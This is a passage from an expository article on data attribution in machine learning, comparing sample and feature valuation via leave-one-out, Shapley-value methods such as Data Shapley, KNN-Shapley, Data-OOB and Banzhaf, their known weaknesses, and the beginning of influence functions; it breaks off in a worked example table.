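# Data attribution for explaining model behaviour: valuing training samples and valuing features compared

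## Samples, features and the value of each

Data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to its training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to fit its training examples, so different examples produce a different model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, define data attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on the model's behaviour. The entity may be one example, a group of examples or a whole dataset, and the behaviour may be a single prediction or the accuracy over a large test set. Developers use the resulting scores to find mislabelled examples, choose what data to gather next and explain odd predictions. Organisations that pool their data can use them to divide the proceeds.

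Most of the literature scores individual examples, which are the rows when the data form a table. Scoring rows is called horizontal valuation, and scoring columns, or features, is called vertical valuation. Both compare models with and without some part of the table, and both usually use the Shapley value, from game theory, to combine many such comparisons into one number.

### Splitting the table

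A model that predicts people's credit scores can be trained on a table in which each row is a sample, representing one person. One column holds the label, the known credit score that the model learns to predict. Every other column is a feature, such as age, income or the number of online purchases last year.

Often no single organisation has the whole table, and competition, privacy law or bureaucracy prevents the parts from being combined. In *Federated Machine Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied federated learning, in which contributors (the people or organisations that supply the parts) train a shared model while each keeps its raw data to itself. They sorted the possible arrangements by what the contributors have in common, and a later survey, *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), credits them with being the first to do so.

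Two regional banks are an example of a horizontal partition. They do much the same business and so record the same features, but few people are customers of both. Combining their records therefore adds rows to the table. A bank and an online shop in the same city form a vertical partition. Most residents use both, but the bank records their income, spending and credit rating, while the shop records what they browse and buy. Once the records have been matched so that each row describes one person, joining them adds columns.

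Supplying samples and supplying features also have different consequences after training. In a horizontal federation, as Yang and colleagues describe it, contributors supply samples and each ends up with the full model. In a vertical one, contributors supply features, each keeps only the parameters for its own features, and they have to cooperate again for every new prediction. The model therefore still runs if a supplier of samples leaves after training, but it loses an input if a supplier of features does.

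The table can also be cut both ways. Yang and colleagues imagine a bank in China and an online shop in the United States, with few customers in common and few features either. They file this under federated transfer learning, for which *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) also has the name "hybrid". Liu, Just and colleagues (2023), in *2D-Shapley*, have a fuller version with four institutions that want to predict credit scores together. Each supplies a block, a sub-table of some samples and some features:

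| | Bank features | Shop features |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in region 1 | Bank 1 | Shop 1 |
| Customers in region 2 | Bank 2 | Shop 2 |

These four blocks fill the table exactly, whereas the pair in China and the United States would fill only two opposite corners. Liu and colleagues exclude the labels from the bargaining by assuming that a separate firm adds them and takes no share of the profit.

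The same mathematics can be used to value small or large units of data. Someone who wants to understand a model will usually score individual samples or features, while someone who wants to pay contributors will score each contributor's data as a whole.

### Explaining a prediction and crediting performance

*Data Valuation in Machine Learning* (Sim, Xu and Low, 2022) describes two uses for scores that value training data. The first is compensation, when several data owners have trained a model together and want to divide its earnings fairly. The second is interpretation, when a model's owner wants to know which training examples are most responsible for its predictions and which are noisy or misleading. A ranking is often enough for interpretation, but compensation also depends on the size of each score.

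The two uses also tend to measure a sample's effect on different things. To explain why a model turned down one loan applicant, an analyst scores the training data by their effect on that prediction. To pay the banks, the analyst scores them by their effect on accuracy over many applicants, and a sample that strongly affected the one prediction may have little effect on overall accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, point out how the two scores are connected. Performance on a test set is usually the negative of the summed errors on individual test cases, and under their method a sample's value for the whole set is then the sum of its values for each case. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) defines a utility for one test sample, because earlier approximate methods scored training data only against the entire test set.

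Researchers use the terms "data attribution" and "data valuation" inconsistently. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat them as synonyms. Deng and colleagues use them interchangeably for methods from game theory, where "valuation" is more common because of the wish to compensate data holders. For Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, valuation is one of several applications of attribution. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes causal attribution from valuation, and also uses "attribution" to mean acknowledging the creator, as in copyright licences. The clearest convention, close to that of Jiao and colleagues, uses "data attribution" as the general term and "data valuation" for the case in which the behaviour scored is overall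 performance, usually to select or pay for data.

Feature attribution is easily confused with vertical valuation. Zhang and colleagues use the term for methods that alter parts of one input to a trained model and observe the output, without using the training table. Vertical valuation scores a whole column across the dataset, though some of its methods also work by removing a feature from a trained model.

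### Utility, leave-one-out and the Shapley value

A valuation needs a utility function U, which scores each subset S of the data. Liu and colleagues write the usual choice as U(S) = acc(A(S)), the accuracy on held-out data of the model that the learning algorithm A produces when trained on S. It is convenient to measure utility as the gain over having no data, so that the empty set scores zero.

A sample's value therefore depends on the model, the prediction task, the other training data and the test data. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a model trained on the records of a thousand patients to predict heart disease. One patient's record may be worth more to a logistic regression than to a neural network, or more for predicting whether a patient will develop the disease than for predicting at what age. Its worth also depends on who the other 999 patients are. Sim and colleagues observe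 that data contributors may not agree on which test data to use, and point to utilities that need no test set, such as how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

The marginal contribution of a piece of data i to a subset S is U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S), the gain from adding it. It can be negative, as when a mislabelled sample makes the model worse. Leave-one-out is the marginal contribution to everything else. With N for the whole of the data, it is

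$$U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

the drop in performance if this piece alone went missing. Computing it takes one extra training run per piece.

Suppose that samples 1 and 2 are identical and that either alone yields a gain of 10 points. The second copy adds nothing, so the pair is also worth 10. Removing either sample leaves the gain unchanged because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives each a value of 0. These zeros correctly measure the effect of losing one copy, but they should not be read as credit or as permission to delete both samples. Sim and colleagues report the same failure for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training samples. They also describe a milder form that does not require exact copies. When the pooled dataset is large and each addition adds less value than the one before, every owner's leave-one-out value shrinks towards zero,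 so a useful but replaceable dataset becomes hard to distinguish from a useless one.

The remedy is to measure the gain at other points too, including before the other copy has been added. Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it with a random order. The players join one at a time, every order is equally likely, and a player's value is the expected gain when that player joins. The two duplicates can join in two orders. In each, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each duplicate averages 5, and the two values add up to the 10 that the pair is worth.

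One of Shapley's examples shows the same contrast in a market. Two players each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Removing either right glove still leaves a pair to sell, so leave-one-out gives its owner nothing. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67. Shapley remarks that a competitive price system would push the price of right gloves to zero, whereas his value gives their owners some credit for their bargaining power. Disagreements about how to pay for redundant data are largely about whether to give that credit.

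Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, write the value of piece i among n pieces in two equivalent forms. The random-order form is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - U(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where π runs through all n! orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of pieces that come before i in that order. Many orders have the same set in front of i. Collecting them gives

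$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\right].$$

The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of a given size that leave out i. Dividing by it gives every size, from the empty set up to all the other pieces, the same total weight of 1/n. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the largest size. The wider average takes more computation, because an exact answer requires the utility of all 2^n subsets and each utility normally takes a training run.

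The standard argument for using this average is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms, which Liu and colleagues state as follows.

- Dummy: if adding i to any subset changes the utility by the same amount c, then i has the value c. A piece that never changes anything gets zero.
- Symmetry: renumbering the pieces does not change their values. It follows that two pieces with the same effect on every subset get the same value.
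- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two others, the values are the same weighted sum. This is what lets Ghorbani and Zou add up values over test cases, and Sim and colleagues note that it also lets two separate servers, each with its own test data, compute their parts independently.
- Efficiency: the values of all the pieces sum to U(N), so the whole gain goes to somebody.

Shapley's original list had three axioms. According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the 1953 efficiency axiom also covered dummy players.

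The efficiency condition is needed to single out the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou list only the other three conditions (with c = 0 in the first), reject leave-one-out for failing to meet them, and conclude that the three alone determine the Shapley formula up to a constant. That cannot be right, because leave-one-out satisfies all three. It gives zero to a piece that never changes anything, treats interchangeable pieces alike, and adds up across utilities. But it violates efficiency, because the duplicates' scores sum to 0 instead of 10, and rescaling two zeros cannot change that. Deng and colleagues explain that dropping efficiency admits a whole family of rules called semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions that need not sum to the total. Both leave-one-out and the Shapley value are semivalues.

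Sim and colleagues consider efficiency important when the values divide actual revenue, but dispensable when only a ranking matters. For payment, however, the Shapley value has a weakness, since it does not satisfy their condition of robustness to cloning. If the owner of sample 1 enters it twice, three identical copies share the 10 points, and this owner collects 6.7 instead of 5. Leave-one-out avoids this problem, but only because it assigns no value to any sample that has a copy.

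### A small table to work with

This example uses the four institutions again, with invented numbers. Sample groups 1 and 2 are the customers of the two regions. Feature group A is what the banks record, and feature group B is what the shops record. Liu and colleagues write h(S, F) for the utility of a model trained on the samples in S with the features in F. In this example, h is the gain in accuracy in percentage points. It is zero if either set is empty, because the model then has no data to learn from.

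| Samples used | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Group 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 14 | 10 | 24 |

We value the sample groups by keeping all the features and treating the two groups as players, so we use only the right-hand column. Group 1 adds 16 if it comes first and 24 − 14 = 10 if it comes after group 2, for an average of 13. Group 2 adds 14 if it comes first and 24 − 16 = 8 if it comes after group 1, for an average of 11.

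The bottom row, which includes all the samples, gives the values of the feature groups. Group A adds 14 if it comes first and 24 − 10 = 14 if it comes after B, so its value is 14. Group B adds 10 in either position, so its value is 10.

Both pairs sum to 24, as efficiency requires. They divide the same 24 points in two ways, so adding all four numbers would count every point twice. The two regions partly duplicate each other, since they are worth 16 and 14 separately but only 24 together. Leave-one-out would give them 10 and 8, leaving six of the 24 points unassigned. The feature groups show no such overlap when the table includes all the customers, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree for them.

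Neither pair of values, however, shows which part of the table mattered. The calculations used only five of the nine entries. They left out the four in the upper left, each the gain from one institution's block alone, so changing those four would not change the values 13, 11, 14 and 10. Yet those entries show how the institutions differ. In region 1 the bank's block alone gains 10 points and the shop's gains 4, while in region 2 the bank's gains 6 and the shop's gains 8. If the institutions were paid by dividing each region's value in the ratio of the feature values, 14 to 10, bank 2 would receive 11 × 14/24 = 6.4 points and shop 2 would receive 4.6, although a model trained on shop 2's block alone gains more than one trained on bank 2's. Paying the four institutions therefore requires a value for each block.

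Liu and colleagues divide any valuation scheme into two modules. The first is a counterfactual, which gives the change in a subset's utility when a piece of data is absent. The second is a rule for averaging those changes over subsets, with weights chosen to meet some standard of fairness. For example, sample group 1 has a gain of 16 or 10, depending on when it joins. Leave-one-out uses only the 10, while the Shapley value averages the two to get 13, so the two methods differ here only in the averaging. Methods can also differ in the counterfactual, for instance by retraining without a feature or by hiding it from a model already trained. Retraining is straightforward when a whole row or column is removed, because the remaining table is complete. Removing only bank 1's block leaves region 1's customers with only shop features, while region 2's customers have both bank and shop features. Someone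 then has to decide how to fill in the missing values before training an ordinary model.

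## Valuing training samples by retraining: Data Shapley

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to the rows of the training table. To find what one customer's record adds to a subset of the others, an analyst trains one model on the subset and another on the subset plus that record, then compares their scores on the same test data. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), the published version of *What is your data worth?*, averages these differences in score using the Shapley weights. Computing the average exactly is infeasible for most datasets, since a table of only 1,000 samples has about 10^301 subsets.

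### Estimating the values from random orders

Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, uses the random-order form of the Shapley value but tries only some of the orders:

1. Train a model on all the samples and record its test score. Resample the test set several times to see how much this score varies by chance, and use that variation to set a tolerance.
2. Put the training samples in a random order.
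3. Add the samples one at a time, retraining after each. The change in the test score is the marginal contribution of the sample just added.
4. Once the score is within the tolerance of the full model's score, stop retraining and record a zero for every sample still waiting.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new order. Keep a running average for each sample, and stop when the averages settle.

The truncation in step 4 adds a small bias to an otherwise unbiased estimate. Ghorbani and Zou accept this because one more sample changes a well-trained model's test score by less than the noise in that score. They compared the estimates with exact values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 samples, small enough to try every subset, and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995. On larger synthetic datasets, they computed contributions for only the first quarter of each order, and the resulting ranking had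 a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

Gradient Shapley needs less computation than the main algorithm and applies to models that learn by gradient descent. It goes through the training samples once in random order, updates the model on one sample at a time and credits that sample with the change in the score. Its values correlated strongly with those of the main algorithm for logistic regression on synthetic data (0.9 or more), but less strongly on two image datasets with wrong labels (0.57 and 0.62).

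Jia and colleagues calculate that, even with sampling, guaranteeing a given level of accuracy for N samples takes on the order of N² log N training runs. They reduce this to N(log N)² by scoring random subsets and using each score to compare many samples at once. *Fast-DataShapley* reduces the computation needed to explain many separate predictions by training a second network to output the Shapley values for any test sample. Building this network still requires training models on many subsets, but a new test sample then needs no retraining.

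### The original experiments

Ghorbani and Zou first tested whether the values could be used to find wrong labels. They corrupted labels in three training sets: 600 of 3,000 emails for a naive Bayes spam filter, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs for a logistic regression, and 100 of 1,000 clothing images for a small neural network. When they inspected the samples from the lowest value upwards, they found the wrong labels early in all three sets. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but on the other two datasets it was little better than inspecting samples at random.

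The second test used patient records from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. For breast cancer and skin cancer separately, Ghorbani and Zou trained a logistic regression on 285 features from each of 1,000 patients, half of whom later received the diagnosis. Before any patients were removed, accuracy was only 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell when they removed the most valuable patients one by one, retraining each time, and rose when they removed the least valuable. They measured these changes on a separate set of patients from the one used to compute the values, so the gain did not come only from fitting that first set.

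Ghorbani and Zou also used Data Shapley to improve a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion. Its 1,155 training images came from a web search and included unrelated and mislabelled pictures, while the test images came from specialists. They deleted the images with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their value. Accuracy on 400 new specialist images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

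However, a low value does not always indicate an error. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 Biobank centres as contributors, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Across all the centres, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this difference explains the negative value, in which case the centre's records could all be correct and still make the general model worse.

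### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

One way to avoid retraining is to use a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training samples and predicts a label from the K stored samples most similar to the new case. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) showed that the exact Shapley values of all N samples can be computed for this classifier in about N log N steps per test case, roughly as many as it takes to sort the samples by distance. Their method, KNN-Shapley, defines utility as the number of the K nearest samples whose label matches the test case's, divided by K.

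Suppose K is 1 and the test case is a customer who repaid a loan. The training set has three customers, A, B and C, from nearest to farthest. A and C repaid, while B's record shows a default. A subset has a utility of 1 if its nearest customer repaid, and 0 if not or if the subset is empty. The table gives each customer's average marginal contribution by the number of customers already present.

| | None present | One present | Two present | Shapley value |
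|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (repaid) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |
| B (defaulted) | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/6 |
| C (repaid) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

B does harm only when it is added to C alone, because it then becomes the nearest neighbour and turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Leave-one-out uses only the "two present" column, where A is nearer than B and determines the prediction, so it gives B a value of 0.

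The recursion reaches the same values without going through the subsets. It starts with C, the farthest customer, which affects the prediction only if it comes first. That happens in a third of all orders, so C's value is 1/3. Replacing B with C changes the prediction only if A is absent, and the subsets without A carry half of the total Shapley weight. Since B has the wrong label and C the right one, B's value is 1/2 lower than C's, at −1/6. No customer is nearer than A, so replacing A with B always changes the prediction, and A's value is 1 higher than B's, at 5/6. The three values sum to 1, the utility of the full set.

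In general, number the samples from nearest to farthest and let c_i be 1 if sample i has the correct label and 0 if not. When N is at least K, the values are

$$\phi_N=\frac{c_N}{N},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The last fraction is the share of the Shapley weight that falls on subsets in which fewer than K samples are nearer than sample i. To value the samples for a whole test set, the analyst averages each sample's value over the test cases.

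Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million samples, and the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than sampling orders. In *Data Valuation with Nearest Neighbor Explainers*, a demonstration for the Python library shapiq, the calculation takes about 0.15 seconds per test case for 100,000 training samples on a laptop. In a small test on the same page, seven of the 75 training samples had flipped labels. Six samples received negative values, all of them among those seven. The shortcut is less useful when nearer neighbours' votes count for more, since the time for the exact calculation then grows as N to the power K.

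These values are exact for a nearest-neighbour model but only a stand-in for other models, and Ghorbani and Zou's results suggest that they may be a poor one. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 Biobank centres for ten cancers under three kinds of model. The rankings from logistic regression and nearest neighbours had an average correlation of 0.32, and for one cancer it was negative. Logistic regression and random forests agreed somewhat better, at 0.52. The choice of utility matters even for nearest-neighbour models. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, replaced the original utility with one closer to the classifier's actual performance and found wrong labels more reliably on most of their datasets.

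### Data-OOB: scoring a sample by models that never saw it

Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, save work by reusing models that an analyst has already trained. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random draw of n samples from the n available, with repeats allowed. Any one sample is missing from about 37% of these draws, and is then "out of bag" for the trees in question. Data-OOB asks how well those trees predict the sample's recorded label:

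$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{b\in O_i} a_{bi}.$$

Here O_i is the set of trees for which sample i is out of bag, and a_bi is 1 if tree b predicts the sample's label and 0 if not. Kwon and Zou used 800 trees, so each sample would be out of bag for about 294 of them. If only 59 of those predicted its label, the sample would score 0.2, and the label would be worth checking.

Data-OOB needs neither retraining nor a separate test set. It scored a million samples with 100 features in under 2.25 hours on one processor, whereas most earlier work on Shapley values had used at most 1,000 samples, according to Kwon and Zou. With 100,000 samples and ten features, it was 54 times faster than KNN-Shapley, which has to sort the training samples again for every test case. It was also better at finding wrong labels than Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and KNN-Shapley on 12 classification datasets.

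Unlike a marginal contribution, which measures how much a sample changes the model's performance, a Data-OOB score measures how well the other samples predict this one. An exact copy elsewhere in the table makes a sample easier to predict and so tends to raise its score, although the copy also makes the sample less necessary. A correct record of an unusual customer may score low even though no other record can replace it. Kwon and Zou do not claim that their method satisfies the Shapley axioms, and they question whether rules for dividing money fairly are relevant to machine learning. Instead, they offer a statistical result that Data-OOB ranks two samples in order of their influence on the forest's out-of-bag accuracy when those influences differ enough. A later method, 2D-OOB, extends the score to single cells of the table.

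### Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf: changing the weights

Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf also compare models retrained with and without a sample, and differ from Data Shapley only in how they weight these comparisons in the average. Both are semivalues, so their values need not sum to the total utility. For the three loan customers, the Beta Shapley column below uses weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for adding a customer to a training set of none, one and two others, which is one of many possible choices.

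| | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Beta Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (repaid) | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| B (defaulted) | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/4 |
| C (repaid) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 7/6 | 3/4 |

Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* presents its weighting as a way to reduce noise. Adding a sample barely changes a model trained on 900 others, so randomness in training and testing can hide the sample's contribution. The same sample makes a larger difference to a model trained on only 20. Putting more weight on small subsets therefore makes good and bad samples easier to tell apart, which helps find wrong labels. However, the weighting gives up the efficiency property and makes the values depend more on how the model behaves with very little data.

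Data Banzhaf gives every subset the same weight, 2^(1−n) for n samples (Diehl and Wilson, 2025, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*). Most subsets are of middling size, so these get most of the total weight, whereas the Shapley value weights every size equally. With 1,000 samples, more than 99% of the subsets that a sample can join have between 450 and 550 members. Very small subsets hardly count, and neither does the nearly full dataset that leave-one-out uses. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed the method to get a more stable ranking of samples, because rankings changed from one training run to the next.

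### Choosing training data by value

An obvious use for the scores is to train on only the k most valuable samples. This treats the worth of a set as the sum of its members' values, which ignores overlap. Suppose the two identical samples from the earlier example, which add 10 points whether one or both are included, are joined by a third that always adds 4. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Keeping the top two samples selects the duplicates, which are worth 10 points together, while one duplicate and the third sample are worth 14.

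*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that the values alone can provide very little information about which of two sets is better. A utility function for n samples has 2^n − 1 entries, one for each non-empty subset, and the Shapley value reduces them to n numbers. Very different utility functions can therefore produce the same Shapley values.

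One example has three contributors and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each contributor holds data from a different source, so any two of them together reach a utility of 2/3. In the second case, contributors 1 and 2 both hold data from the first two sources, and contributor 3 holds data from the third. Contributors 1 and 2 together still reach 2/3, but 1 and 3 together reach 1. Every contributor has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so a buyer who sees only the values cannot know which pair to choose.

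Wang and colleagues show that the same ambiguity exists for any pair of datasets and any set of values. In the worst case, no rule that uses only the values can choose the better dataset more reliably than random guessing. They extend the result to leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf.

That worst case covers all possible utility functions, but real learning algorithms produce only some of them. Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which selection by value works. If a dataset has k clean samples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad sample with a clean one never lowers the utility, then the k samples with the highest Shapley values are the best subset of size k. Selection also works, for any k, when the utility has the form f(w₀ + Σwᵢ), where each sample has a fixed weight wᵢ and f is increasing. A sample's weight then doesn't depend on what else is in the set, which rules out the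 problem with duplicates.

Their experiments with logistic regression fit this account. When all the labels were correct, samples selected by their Data Shapley values did about as well as random ones, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. After Wang and colleagues flipped a large share of the labels, the selected samples matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets of the same size. James Zou coauthored both this paper and the original one, and the newer results narrow the claims made for the method without overturning them. The values are good at separating bad data from good data, but much less reliable for choosing among good samples. Since a dataset's owner may not know which situation applies, Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a function of the form above to the utilities already computed. In their tests, a close fit predicted that Data Shapley would work well for selection,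 at least among versions of the same dataset.

### How far the values depend on the analyst

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested how much imputation, a routine data-cleaning step before valuation, changes the sample values. They took nine complete tabular datasets, deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in various patterns, and handled the missing entries in 12 ways, from dropping incomplete rows to predicting each missing entry from the other columns. They then valued the samples with truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, Gradient Shapley, leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf.

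Under all four methods, the ranking of the samples depended on which repair was used. One comparison used a dataset on contraceptive choice with 30% of entries missing, which was repaired either by dropping incomplete columns or by predicting the missing entries. The two Shapley rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so roughly a third of all pairs of samples were ranked in opposite order.

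Naggita and LaChance call such changes statistically significant, but the p-value they cite shows only that the two rankings are related. The evidence of instability is how far the correlation falls below 1, and some of that gap may come from sampling noise in the estimates. Dropping a column also leaves a model with fewer features, so one would expect the samples' values to change. Ghorbani and Zou had already warned that a value holds only for a given algorithm, performance measure and training set. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not help a contributor whose payment depends on how a buyer fills in other people's missing entries.

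Naggita and LaChance also found that removing low-valued samples can worsen class imbalance. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs had succeeded, and the rare failures tended to have lower Shapley values, so discarding the lowest-valued samples removed failures disproportionately. Removing the bottom 20% worsened class balance in most of the nine datasets. The choice of utility is probably part of the cause, since plain accuracy depends mainly on getting the common class right. Class-wise Shapley, a variant that separates a sample's effect on its own class from its effect on others, largely removed the difference in values between the two classes in the climate data. Naggita and LaChance propose that published data values include a "DValCard" documenting the design choices and intended use, and they argue against using the values to set prices.

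Diehl and Wilson's criticism goes further, because it concerns choices that do not change the final model. Shapley values depend on models trained on subsets too small for anyone to use in practice. Ordinary linear regression with 100 features, for example, has no unique solution for fewer than 100 samples. An analyst could switch to a more constrained regression for those subsets or assign them a value of zero, and both choices are defensible. One widely used software package ignores subsets of fewer than five samples by default.

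In the loan example, such a rule can change the values substantially. Suppose the analyst decides that one customer is too few to train on and gives all single-customer subsets a utility of 0. The full model and its prediction stay the same, but A's value falls from 5/6 to 2/3, B's rises from −1/6 to 1/6, and C's falls from 1/3 to 1/6. B now has a positive value, equal to C's, even though its label points the wrong way.

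Diehl and Wilson measured the effect on five real datasets. They varied the cut-off size below which a subset counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset, and scaled the payments so that the average sample earned 1. On a credit dataset, the median sample's payment could differ by about 5 between the most and least favourable cut-offs, and some samples' payments by as much as 15. They also varied the cost of false alarms relative to correct detections and, for regression, switched between the mean squared error and its square root, which changes the values even though it never changes which of two models is better.

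The choice of utility has a smaller but still noticeable effect on data cleaning. If a filter discards the lowest-valued 10% of samples, between 2% and 5% of all samples could be kept or discarded depending on the utility.

This freedom also makes the values easy to manipulate, even if every contributor reports their data accurately. An analyst who wants to favour certain contributors can compute the values under several reasonable utilities and report the most convenient result. Trying different cut-offs takes little extra computation, because the analyst can reuse the same subset scores.

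Data Banzhaf's rankings were much more stable than Data Shapley's when the rule for small subsets changed, because it gives those subsets little weight, but they were about as unstable when the performance measure changed. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets altogether, and its ranking stays the same under any change of scale that keeps better models ahead of worse ones. It is the most stable of these methods in that respect, but it still gives duplicates zero value.

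In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025) represent each sample as a point in a low-dimensional space where every utility under consideration corresponds to a linear function, and use this to calculate how robust a ranking is to a change of utility. An analyst can then check whether the choice of utility matters for a particular dataset before defending the results. If it does, the calculation cannot show which utility is right, and contributors who expect payment would need to agree on one beforehand. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly their Data Shapley values, which they considered more useful for insight into the data.

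### Values in large and changing datasets

A Data Shapley value is also specific to one dataset. A record that has a high value in a seller's table may be worth more or less in a buyer's. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) address this by averaging a sample's Data Shapley value over datasets of a given size drawn from the same population. This distributional Shapley value equals the expected gain from adding the sample to a random dataset of random size. They prove that, for sufficiently stable learning algorithms, similar samples get similar values and a small shift in the population changes the values only slightly. Because the distributional value is an average, a particular buyer may still gain more or less than that.

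Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, kept the original definition and worked out what happens to one contributor's value as others join. Single samples are the special case in which each contributor brings one row. With I contributors in total, contributor i's value comes close to

$$\frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right),$$

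where n_i is the number of samples that i supplies and n̄ the average number that the others supply. The quantity c_i measures whether i's data differ from everyone else's in a direction that raises the utility. The sum appears because a contributor who joins k others makes up a share of the pool proportional to about 1/k, and the Shapley value averages over every k.

The value of a contributor whose c_i is not zero therefore shrinks in proportion to log I / I. Going from 100 contributors to 10,000 makes it about 53 times smaller, whereas the leave-one-out value becomes about 100 times smaller under the same approximation. The Shapley value declines more slowly because it still includes contributions to small groups, and Diehl and Wilson found that how to treat those groups is very much open to choice.

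The result also means that estimates should be judged by their relative error, because with thousands of contributors an error that looks tiny may be larger than the value itself. Tamine and colleagues show that the relative error stays small if the number of random orders grows faster than I²/(log I)², where I is the number of contributors. For 10,000 contributors, that is on the scale of a million orders. The bound is cautious, since sampling random orders converged faster than the theory required in their simulations with up to 3,500 contributors.

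The analysis assumes that contributors are independent draws from one population and that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of the pooled data. The second assumption implies that copying every row of a dataset leaves its utility unchanged, and that more data help only by changing the mix. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that complex training procedures may not fit these assumptions, so for neural networks the formula can for now serve as a benchmark for estimates but cannot replace them.

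## Tracing one prediction to training samples: influence functions and their successors

Data Shapley needs many training runs and usually scores samples by their effect on overall accuracy. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing a training sample would change a single prediction, such as one rejected loan application. Statisticians developed them from the 1970s to check how far a fitted model depends on single data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

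### Deriving the influence function

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian is a square table of how fast each gradient entry changes as each parameter increases, so it describes the curvature of the loss. In a model with one parameter, the gradient and the Hessian are each a single number.

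Let L(z, θ) be the loss on sample z with parameters θ, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss over n samples. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Give sample z a small extra weight ε. At θ̂ the slope of the average loss was zero, but the extra weight adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ̂), so θ̂ is no longer the minimum.
2. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the slope by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The slope returns to zero when Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
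3. Removing z takes away a weight of 1/n, so set ε = −1/n. The parameters then move by about H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)/n.
4. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the loss on the test case.

The result is an estimate of how much the test loss would change if z were missing:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

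A positive value means the loss would rise without z, so z helps with this prediction. The estimate tends to be large for samples the model fits badly and for samples that push the parameters in a direction about which the other samples contain little information.

Suppose an online shop predicts what its customers spend (y, in hundreds of euros a month) from their income (x, in thousands). The model is y = θx, and the loss is half the squared error. For one customer, the gradient is −x(y − θx) and the Hessian is x². The best fit to the four customers below is θ = 2.

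| Customer | Income x | Spending y | Gradient at θ = 2 | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
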